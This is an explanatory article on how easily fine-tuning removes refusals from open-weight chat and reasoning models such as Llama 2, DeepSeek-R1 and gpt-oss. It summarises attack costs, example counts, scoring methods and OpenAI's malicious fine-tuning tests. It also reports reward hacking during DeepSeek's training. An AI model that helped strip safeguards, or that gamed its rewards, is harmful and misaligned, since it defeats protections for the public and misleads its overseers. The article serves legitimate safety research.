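# Fine-tuning robustness of open-weight reasoning models trained with heavy reinforcement learning

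## What is safety training, and how easily did fine-tuning remove it from earlier chat models?

Fine-tuning robustness is how much further training it takes to remove a behaviour from an AI model while keeping the model capable. Most of the research has studied refusal, which is when a language model declines to help with a request for, say, a phishing campaign or a poison. Robustness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. A model's "weights" are its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds.

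In 2023 and 2024, several groups showed that small, cheap training runs could remove refusals from the open chat models of the time. Developers have since released open reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and gpt-oss, from OpenAI. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they went through far more training after the initial stage than the chat models did. One might expect their refusals to be harder to remove. To judge whether they are, readers need to know how developers trained chat models to refuse and how little further training it took to undo that.

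### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text across an enormous collection of documents, and picks up language, facts and a good deal of skill. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at this point as unable to follow instructions and without safety guardrails. It may respond to a question with more questions, since many documents continue that way. Developers commonly filter unsafe text out of the documents before pre-training, according to *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026).

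Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) typically follows: the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or running code against tests. These checks cost little and need no human opinion, so developers can run very many of them. This kind of RL expanded the post-training of reasoning models, but its maths problems contain nothing for a model to refuse.

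Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, the model attacked in most of the early experiments, is a well-documented example. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three steps. Meta first used SFT on safe answers, then RLHF on deliberately difficult prompts with a separate reward model for safety. Finally, it used context distillation, in which the model answers prompts that begin with a safety instruction and is then trained on those safer answers with the instruction removed.

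Safety training produces refusals, short replies in which the model declines a request and may explain why. This behavior is learned and stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so further training can change it. A company that keeps its weights private can screen the data that customers upload for fine-tuning, or withdraw a model that turns out badly. Publishing the weights gives up both controls. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Few Steps Further* that the developer can act only before release, and whoever holds the weights decides on every change after that.

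The cost of fine-tuning used to offer some protection, because adjusting every weight in a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) largely removed that obstacle by freezing the original weights and training only a small add-on. Where a layer multiplies its input *x* by a large weight matrix *W*, LoRA computes *Wx + BAx* and trains only the thin matrices *A* and *B*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 (the rank is the short side of *A* and *B*) holds about 65,000. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trained parameters than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory. The finished add-on is a small file that works on anyone else's copy of the same model.

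### Robustness as a dose

Saying that fine-tuning "removes" refusals is not very informative without saying how much fine-tuning it takes. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) frames this in terms of an attacker's budget. The defender sets a threshold for the highest level of harmfulness it will accept. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training pushes it past that threshold, and weak resistance if doing so takes at least a certain number of training steps, preferably more than the attacker's budget allows.

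Weak resistance is a dose, and it needs a second condition, because wrecking a model also stops it refusing. Let *R(t)* be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses after *t* units of further training, and *A(t)* its score on a test of general ability. Its fine-tuning robustness is then

the smallest *t* for which *R(t) ≤ r* and *A(t) ≥ (1 − m) × A(0)*,

where *r* is the refusal level that counts as removal and *m* is the share of ability that an attacker can afford to lose. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for testing how models stand up to tampering, set *m* at 10% on a broad exam called MMLU-Pro. When they lifted the limit, some models scored as very harmful but had lost the skill that would make them useful for harm.

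*t* can be measured in examples, training steps or dollars, which do not convert neatly into one another. The developer also does not control how much fine-tuning is done. Zloczower and colleagues built six published defences against harmful fine-tuning into four open-weight models, then kept training them for longer than such tests usually run. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, although some runs also reduced its abilities. A model's resistance to fine-tuning on 100 examples is therefore weak evidence that it would resist 10,000.

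Researchers have measured the harm itself in several ways that are easy to confuse. The crudest is to count refusals, often by searching the replies for stock phrases. Another measure, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) calculates it by having a classifier score each reply 1 if it matches the forbidden behaviour and 0 if it does not, then averaging the scores. Volkov counted eleven versions of this measure in the literature, with different prompts and classifiers. The rate measures whether a model attempts to reply, regardless of the reply's quality, and Volkov warned that a model with a high rate may be writing gibberish.

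Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a score to deal with that problem. Their test set has 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, each with an answer that a person could check. A grading model notes whether the reply refused (1 for yes, 0 for no) and marks it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it was. After rescaling those two marks to run from 0 to 1,

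*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2*.

Any refusal scores 0. A reply that complies and is rated 4 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A reply that complies but contains nothing useful scores close to 0.

Results depend heavily on how replies are graded. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to slip past safety training. Phrase-matching overstated the jailbreaks' success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own grader was off by 0.01. One reason was that jailbreaks tended to make the models less capable as well as more willing. The early fine-tuning experiments had to check separately whether fine-tuning also made models less capable.

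### What the experiments of 2023 and 2024 found

Three papers on removing safety training through fine-tuning appeared in October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned one open model and one closed model on tiny sets of harmful examples. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight open chat models from five organisations. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) attacked the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family. Volkov's work on Llama 3 followed in July 2024. In the table, "7B" means seven billion parameters, and a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor.

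| Work | Model | Harmful examples | Cost or time | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 | under $0.20 | 1.8% of answers rated most harmful | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10 | 5 training steps | 0.3% rated most harmful | 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | eight chat models, 7B to 13B | 100 | 1 GPU-hour | 0–25.5% of answers in violation | 98.0–99.5% |
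| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | about 5,000 | under $200 | 744 of 783 requests refused | 5 of 783 refused |
| Volkov | Llama 3 8B | about 5,000 or 18,000 | 5 minutes, under $0.50 | 0–23% attack success, by category | 86–97% |
| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | about 5,000 or 18,000 | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | 6–40% attack success, by category | 91–100% |

The rows report different measures. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5 and reported the share that received a 5, so answers that complied only weakly did not count. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals twice, once by matching phrases and once by having a person read every reply, and used the higher count. Volkov's ranges exclude the copyright category of HarmBench, a public test set. That category is scored by whether the model reproduces the protected text, and the unmodified and modified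 models scored about the same on it.

Only two of these groups varied the number of training examples. With 50 examples, Llama 2-Chat 7B rose to 80.3% on the measure that Qi and colleagues used, and another 50 did not raise it further. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, Yang and colleagues found violations in 93.0% of answers after 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500. So the first 50 examples produced most of the effect. The effect also extended to topics and languages absent from the training examples. Yang and colleagues' test questions came from categories of harm that the examples left out, and although the examples were all in English, the 13B model afterwards gave violating answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

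These models mostly kept their abilities. The same 13B model averaged 55.8 on six ability tests before the attack and 55.1 after it. Llama 2-Chat 70B went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Volkov also reports minimal loss, which is accurate for most of the tests, but on grade-school mathematics Llama 3 8B fell from 76.0% to 67.6% and the 70B model from 91.6% to 87.0%. Volkov used an abbreviated test, so some of the drop may be noise. But the 8B model lost 11% of its starting score, so the attack on it would have counted as a failure under a 10% margin applied to mathematics alone, and mathematics is a large part of what people want from a reasoning model.

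Safety training could be weakened even without harmful examples. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic and merely encouraged obedience, and fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of most-harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Benign fine-tuning, meaning training for an everyday purpose, also raised this share, which is more awkward for ordinary users because they could weaken a model's safety by accident. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. A second collection, Dolly, raised it slightly less (4.5% to 23.9%, and 0.6% to 12.1%). These increases were far smaller than those from ten harmful examples, even though Alpaca contains tens of thousands of harmless ones. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its earlier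 training as it learns from the new examples, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness, but they do not choose between these explanations.

The price column is a poor basis for comparing models from different years. Volkov estimates that removing the safety training from a model of roughly Llama 3 8B's ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is an extrapolation to a 65B model, because it took a model that large to match what an 8B model could do in 2024. Training software also became several times faster over that period. The drop in GPU-hours therefore doesn't show that safety training got weaker. The number of examples or training steps is a better measure, though still imperfect.

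The basic finding has held up. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues found that each of 21 open-weight models had at least one kind of tampering that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

### The hypothesis

One explanation for why fine-tuning removed refusals so easily is that safety training was a small share of all the training the model had received. Llama 2-Chat's safety training used about 100,000 examples, according to Yang and colleagues, while its pre-training covered some two trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If so, a much larger post-training budget should make refusals harder to remove, which can be tested on the newer reasoning models.

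It has a formal version. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a device for compressing the datasets it has trained on. When a little new training disturbs the model, they derive, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

*size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset*.

They compare this to springs joined end to end, where one pull stretches the weakest spring furthest. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training data as safety data, fine-tuning that moves the model slightly away from its pre-training moves it 10,000 times as far from its safety training. The derivation depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which the paper names as its main theoretical limitation. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites the result among several reasons for thinking that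 post-training alignment is shallow. The result also has an encouraging implication, which is that a larger safety dataset would make safety training harder to undo.

The experiments in the same paper suggest the opposite. Ji and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety declined faster during the unsafe training and ended up lower. Ji and colleagues call this "rebound". If it carried over to larger training runs, heavier safety training would make a model safer at release but cause its safety to collapse faster under later unsafe fine-tuning.

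Two other experiments changed the amount of safety data and found modest support for the hypothesis. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, gave Llama 2 7B either 22,500 or 65,600 examples of preference training and then fine-tuned it on harmless maths problems. The attack success rate afterwards was 33% with the smaller amount and 15% with the larger. Against harmful examples, however, even the version with 65,600 ended at 63%. Hsiung and colleagues started from a Llama 2 base model and added 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 safety examples. Their results, as the percentage of test answers that were harmful, were these:

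| Safety examples | Before further training | After benign fine-tuning (Alpaca) | After 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.3% | 55.3% | 75.3% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 76.3% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 66.7% |
| about 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 64.0% |

In the two right-hand columns, more safety data helped against both accidental damage and deliberate attack, but about twice as much against accidental damage. When the model had been trained on 1,000 safety examples, fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples left it no safer than a model with no safety training. With nearly 8,000 safety examples, it still gave harmful answers almost two-thirds of the time after the same fine-tuning.

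These results don't settle the question for reasoning models, partly because of the difference in scale and partly because the experiments added *safety* data. The developers of reasoning models added post-training in general, mostly on mathematics, code and the use of software tools. Under Ji and colleagues' theory, a long RL run on mathematics counts as another large dataset. The model would resist losing what it learned from that data, but the theory doesn't imply that its refusals would also become harder to remove. The hypothesis therefore has a weaker version, that more safety training makes refusals last longer, and a stronger version, that more post-training of any kind does.

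Yang and colleagues list the amount of safety data used to train most of their eight models, which ranges from 70,000 to 200,000 examples. The violation rates after the attack show no relation to that amount, but every model's rate was 98% or higher, so the attack was too strong to show which model was more robust. A useful comparison needs less fine-tuning, or violation rates measured at several amounts of it.

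If the hypothesis holds, those curves should separate when a reasoning model and a chat model of similar size are fine-tuned on the same harmful examples. The chat model should stop refusing after 50 or 100 examples, as Llama 2-Chat did, while the reasoning model should need thousands, or should lose more than a tenth of its ability before it stops refusing. Benign fine-tuning should also weaken the reasoning model's refusals less than it weakened those of Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the hypothesis fails, the reasoning model will stop refusing after about as many examples as earlier chat models needed, roughly a hundred at a cost of a few dollars, and will keep its mathematical ability. If rebound occurs, the more heavily trained model would stop refusing first.

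A small shift would be the hardest result to interpret. A model that needed 300 examples where Llama 2-Chat needed 100 would support the hypothesis, but anyone could still remove its refusals in an afternoon for a few dollars.

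## How much reinforcement learning did the new models get, and how much of it was about safety?

To distinguish the stronger version of the hypothesis (any post-training helps) from the weaker one (only safety training helps), we need to know how much post-training each model received in total and how much of it rewarded the model for handling harmful requests safely. Developers are more willing to publish the total than the safety portion. We start with DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, because DeepSeek has published more than most developers.

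### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had been pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens but not post-trained.

R1-Zero received RL and nothing else. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program scores them for correctness and format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

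*advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation*.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers to a maths problem are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Neither of the two rewards was related to safety.

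R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four further stages:

| Stage | Starting point | Training | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base | thousands of readable reasoning examples, adapted from R1-Zero's answers | none described |
| Reasoning RL | the model from the first SFT | checkable problems, plus a reward for keeping to one language | none described |
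| Second SFT | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | 804,745 examples, mostly mathematics and code | not counted separately |
| Final RL | the model from the second SFT | 1,700 steps | a safety reward in the last 400 steps |

DeepSeek started the second SFT from the base model, so neither R1-Zero's weights nor the weights from the reasoning RL stage carried over into R1. The model from that stage wrote solutions, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones as examples for the second SFT. Most of the reasoning RL therefore reached R1 only as text to imitate. The R1 that people download was trained with two or three passes over about 800,000 examples, followed by 1,700 steps of RL.

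The scores at each stage suggest that the reasoning RL had narrow effects. It raised AIME accuracy from 59.0% to 74.0%, but the score on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, hardly changed (71.7 to 72.0), and the score on ArenaHard, which measures how well a judge likes the model's answers, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. In the final RL stage, which included rewards for general behaviour, ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Guo and colleagues did not publish safety scores for each stage, so these figures don't show how the reasoning RL affected refusals. But there is little reason to assume that it strengthened them, since it did so little for other behaviour outside mathematics, code and science.

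### What it cost

The version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives the cost in hours on the H800, an Nvidia chip. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, the SFT data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. For the base model, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 hours of pre-training on the same kind of chip, so

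*147,000 / 2,664,000 ≈ 5.5%*.

According to the same report, post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek made from this base. The table compares these figures.

| Model | Post-training, in H800-hours | Share of the base model's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat model) | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without R1-Zero and the SFT data | 41,000 | 1.5% |
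| DeepSeek-R1, everything included | 147,000 | 5.5% |

Post-training grew about 29-fold between two models with the same base by the fullest count, and about eightfold by the narrower one. The narrower count suits fine-tuning robustness better because it leaves out work on a different set of weights. It is still on the high side, since the 41,000 hours appear to include the reasoning RL that DeepSeek later set aside. V3 is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek trained it partly on reasoning distilled from the R1 series.

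GPU-hours are also a poor guide to how far training moved a model, because in RL the chips spend much of their time generating answers and only part of it adjusting weights. The theory of Ji and colleagues depends on the size of each dataset, and by that measure R1's post-training is still tiny compared with its pre-training. The examples in the second SFT averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pre-training. If DeepSeek kept the batch size and length limit of the earlier RL, the final RL stage added at most about 28 billion tokens, or another 0.2%.

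R1's post-training is much larger than Llama 2-Chat's safety training in absolute terms, but it is still small compared with R1's pre-training, and most of it is not about safety.

### How much of R1's training rewarded safe behaviour

Guo and colleagues describe only one safety reward, which DeepSeek used in the last 400 steps of the final RL stage. In those steps, DeepSeek added general questions to the mathematics and code, and scored the responses with two reward models. One scored the helpfulness of the final answer, and the other scored the safety of both the answer and the chain of thought. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, each paired with a response labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

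The 106,000 prompts are close in number to the 100,000 or so safety examples behind Llama 2-Chat, but they trained the scorer, and R1 learned only from the scores. The pool of RL questions that R1 itself had to answer held only 12,000 about harmlessness, alongside 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 66,000 general questions. It is unclear from the paper whether the general questions include the harmlessness ones, which make up 8% of the pool if so and 7% if not.

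R1 probably did not see all 12,000 harmlessness questions. If each step still used 32 questions, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 questions of every kind, including mathematics. If DeepSeek sampled in proportion to the pool, about 1,000 of these concerned harmlessness, with 16 scored answers to each. DeepSeek has not published the actual mix and may have favoured harmlessness questions, but their number must still be well below 12,800.

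DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training with rewards from a model led to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds ways to score well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one run with the helpfulness reward, the score kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. A program that checks a sum is much harder to exploit. Developers can therefore extend RL on mathematics and code for thousands of steps, whereas RL on harmlessness depends on a scorer that becomes less reliable as training continues. This partly explains why total post-training could grow so much without safety training growing alongside it.

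The second SFT may also include some safety training. Its general portion has 177,812 examples of tasks such as writing, factual questions, translation and role-play, and DeepSeek took some of them from the data for V3. This portion is 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because mathematics and code answers are much longer. Guo and colleagues do not say how many of the general examples are refusals.

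A safety reward can also favor answering over refusing, because the safety model separates safe responses from unsafe ones, and a careful answer with a warning can be safe. DeepSeek ranked such an answer above a flat refusal when it tested its models on 1,120 of its own questions. Without the online service's external filter, R1 declined 5.6% of these questions and gave unsafe answers to 25.2%, while V3 declined 8.1% and gave unsafe answers to 17.6%. R1 was therefore less safe than V3 before any tampering, despite having had far more post-training. The comparison can't show why, since the two models differ in their SFT data as well as their RL. Because R1 refuses less to begin with, a fine-tuning attack on it can look weaker than it is if a researcher reports only the change in refusals.

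### DeepSeek's later models

Post-training continued to grow, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts its budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost. The report does not give the hours, but if the comparison is with the original V3's 2,664,000 hours, the budget was above 266,000 hours, nearly twice R1's total. The report lists too little post-training compute as one of three weaknesses of open models and suggests that more would improve reasoning further.

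The extra compute went largely into skills. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with large-scale RL in six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, coding agents and search agents. (An agent is a model that works through a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a terminal.) The specialists then wrote training data for the final model, which went through thousands more steps of RL. For the agent part alone, DeepSeek lists about 85,000 tasks:

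| Kind of agent task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 |
| Fixing software | 24,667 |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 |
| General tasks in artificial environments | 4,417 |

None of the six domains is safety. The last RL stage combines reasoning, agent tasks and "human alignment", but no figure is given for human alignment. The term presumably also covers helpfulness and style, so only part of it would concern harmful requests.

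DeepSeek mixed the three ingredients into one stage to avoid catastrophic forgetting, where later training erases what earlier training taught. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that training in separate stages commonly causes this. If DeepSeek ran its reasoning RL last, that training might undo the alignment training, much as an outsider's fine-tuning might. This bears on the hypothesis because a developer that believed heavy RL fixed a model's earlier behaviour in place would not need the precaution.

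DeepSeek also made an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with RL on reasoning data only and a weaker penalty for long answers. Comparing Speciale with the standard V3.2 in a fine-tuning test would be unusually informative, because only the standard model's RL included alignment data. The match isn't perfect, since Speciale also had extra training on mathematical proofs.

With the next generation it becomes harder to say what "heavy RL" means. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the RL-trained specialists but replaces the mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The final model, the student, writes its own answers, and training pulls its predictions for each next token towards those of more than ten specialist teachers. In symbols, training minimises

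*w₁ × D(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × D(student, teacher 2) + …*,

where *D* measures how far the student's predictions are from a teacher's, and the weights *w* reflect how much each teacher matters. The student learns from text that it wrote itself, as in RL, but it copies a teacher's preferences and no longer chases a score. If one of the teachers had learned to refuse firmly, the student could pick that up. DeepSeek's description of the pipeline mentions experts in mathematics and coding and does not say whether any teacher specialised in safety.

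*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a conventional sequence of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, and attributes "essentially all" of the gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable tasks and environments. Nearly two years after R1, DeepSeek was still putting its effort into training whose results a machine can check, and a machine can't check whether a model should have refused a borderline chemistry question.

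### gpt-oss and deliberative alignment

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and that the smaller model needed almost ten times fewer. OpenAI lists these figures under pre-training and does not say whether they include RL. It also does not disclose how much compute went to RL, so there is no ratio to compare with R1's 5.5%.

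OpenAI says it trained the models using RL techniques similar to those behind o3, its closed reasoning model, on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. It also trained them to browse the web, run Python code and call developer-defined functions. All this resembles DeepSeek's training, but the two companies' safety training differs.

During post-training, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, its method of training a model to reason about a written safety policy before answering. In older safety training, a model has to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers, whereas deliberative alignment teaches it the rules directly. OpenAI first has a model answer prompts with the policy included, then uses SFT to teach the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the policy text. This is close to the context distillation that Meta used for Llama 2-Chat,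 but it also trains the chain of thought. RL follows, with a reward model that is given the policy and scores answers against it. OpenAI says it used the method to teach gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of content, resist jailbreaks and put its developer's instructions above a user's.

The hypothesis is most plausible for models trained with deliberative alignment, such as gpt-oss. In R1, RL on mathematics was largely separate from training on the safety reward. When gpt-oss refuses, it relies on step-by-step reasoning, the same skill that the rest of its RL built up. More reasoning training might then make refusals more reliable, and perhaps harder to remove by fine-tuning. But a model that refuses because of what it writes in its chain of thought might stop refusing once fine-tuning changes what it writes there. The model card has too little detail to settle this, since it covers deliberative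 alignment in one sentence and gives no number of examples, steps or hours.

OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the pre-training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, reusing filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. Filtering aims to keep the model from learning this material, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains less. OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning the model to be dangerous. If a fine-tuned gpt-oss gives poor answers about pathogens, the cause may be the filtering, so the poor answers are only weak evidence that its refusals held.

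A comparison between gpt-oss and an older chat model therefore changes at least three things at once: the amount of RL, the method of safety training and the contents of the pre-training data. R1 is a cleaner test of the stronger version of the hypothesis, that any kind of heavy post-training makes refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning, because its post-training grew a great deal while its safety training stayed modest. If R1's refusals turn out to be as fragile as Llama 2-Chat's, that would be evidence against this version. A large amount of *safety* RL might still work, but none of the published open-model recipes described here shows that a developer has tried it.

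### Which models had RL of their own

Many models with "R1" in their names had no RL from DeepSeek. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six distilled models, which it made by fine-tuning existing open models for two or three passes over the roughly 800,000 examples used in R1's second round of SFT.

| Distilled model | Starting model |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
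| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

DeepSeek collected the 800,000 examples before R1's final RL stage, the one with the safety reward, so that reward didn't affect the distilled models even indirectly. Whatever they learned from DeepSeek about refusing came from the general portion of the SFT data, and nobody has counted the refusals in it.

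Only R1-Distill-Llama-70B started from an "Instruct" model, which Meta had already post-trained as a chat assistant, including safety training. Distillation then fine-tuned it on a large dataset, mostly of harmless mathematics and code. One pass over the much smaller Alpaca dataset was enough to weaken the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 7B, so R1-Distill-Llama-70B may have lost some of Meta's safety training before any attacker modified it.

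Similarly, Alibaba trained the largest Qwen3 models with RL and the smaller ones mainly by distillation from the larger ones.

Distilled models provide only weak evidence about what heavy RL does to refusals. Researchers may be tempted to use them in place of R1 because fine-tuning 8 billion parameters takes far less compute than fine-tuning R1's 671 billion, and because they write the same long chains of thought and do well on the same mathematics tests. But if R1-Distill-Llama-8B stops refusing after fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, that result describes a model that had SFT on reasoning text and little or no safety training. Stronger evidence can come only from models such as R1 itself, gpt-oss and the larger Qwen3 models.

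## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible?

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in dangerous fields, to find out what an attacker could make of it after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is of little use for judging a model that anyone can modify.

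gpt-oss is also the model for which the hypothesis looked most plausible, since OpenAI used RL to teach it both to reason and to refuse. But OpenAI mainly wanted to measure danger, and Wallace and colleagues spend only two short paragraphs on how they removed the refusals.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra post-training but not build a model of this level from scratch. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours used to train gpt-oss-120b. Lermen and colleagues, by contrast, spent under $200 on Llama 2-Chat 70B.

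OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, using the RL software behind its own reasoning models. It first removed the model's refusals, then tried to make one version better at biology and another better at cybersecurity. It started from a near-final version of gpt-oss, so the scores differ slightly from those in OpenAI's model card, which describes the released version.

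OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

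### Removing the refusals

To remove the refusals, Wallace and colleagues added a stage of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They needed only mild tuning of the training settings. OpenAI has made "helpful-only" versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent, in the same way.

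gpt-oss therefore does not have strong resistance, the kind that no amount of harmful training can overcome. It may still have weak resistance, but nobody can tell how much from this experiment. Wallace and colleagues give no number of examples, steps or GPU-hours for the anti-refusal stage, and no curve of refusals against training.

The closest thing to a training curve is a plot from the biology run. On a test that the released version refuses to take, the model's score rises past the human baseline as training continues. But the score reflects both willingness to answer and knowledge, and the caption describes the horizontal axis only as linear in the number of steps.

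The seven-figure budget is an assumption about what an attacker could afford for the whole project, not the cost of removing the refusals, which may have been a tiny part of it. We can infer little about that cost from the choice of RL. Wallace and colleagues preferred RL because it changes how a model refuses while largely preserving how it reasons. They cite earlier work that removed safeguards from open models with SFT, but they do not report trying SFT on gpt-oss's refusals. A few hundred SFT examples might have removed the refusals for a few dollars, or might have damaged the chain of thought.

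The result counts against the version of the hypothesis in which RL bound gpt-oss's refusals tightly to its reasoning. If it had, removing the refusals should have damaged the reasoning and lowered the model's GPQA scores. The scores did not fall, although GPQA is a single test and the paper does not give the before-and-after figures. OpenAI had used RL to teach the model to refuse, and more RL with the opposite reward was enough to remove the refusals.

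### Biology

For biology, OpenAI used RL to train gpt-oss to answer specialist questions while searching the web, and mixed in the anti-refusal training. Wallace and colleagues then ran four internal tests. The expert scores in the table come from people with PhDs in relevant fields, except for the Gryphon score, which is an approximate expert baseline.

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
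|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | finding mistakes in published lab procedures | 54%; median expert 42% | below both | lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | finding mistakes in procedures that are not online | 36.4% | below | lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% for the experts' consensus; 63% for a strong individual | between the two | one point higher |
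| Gryphon Free Response | long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | lower |

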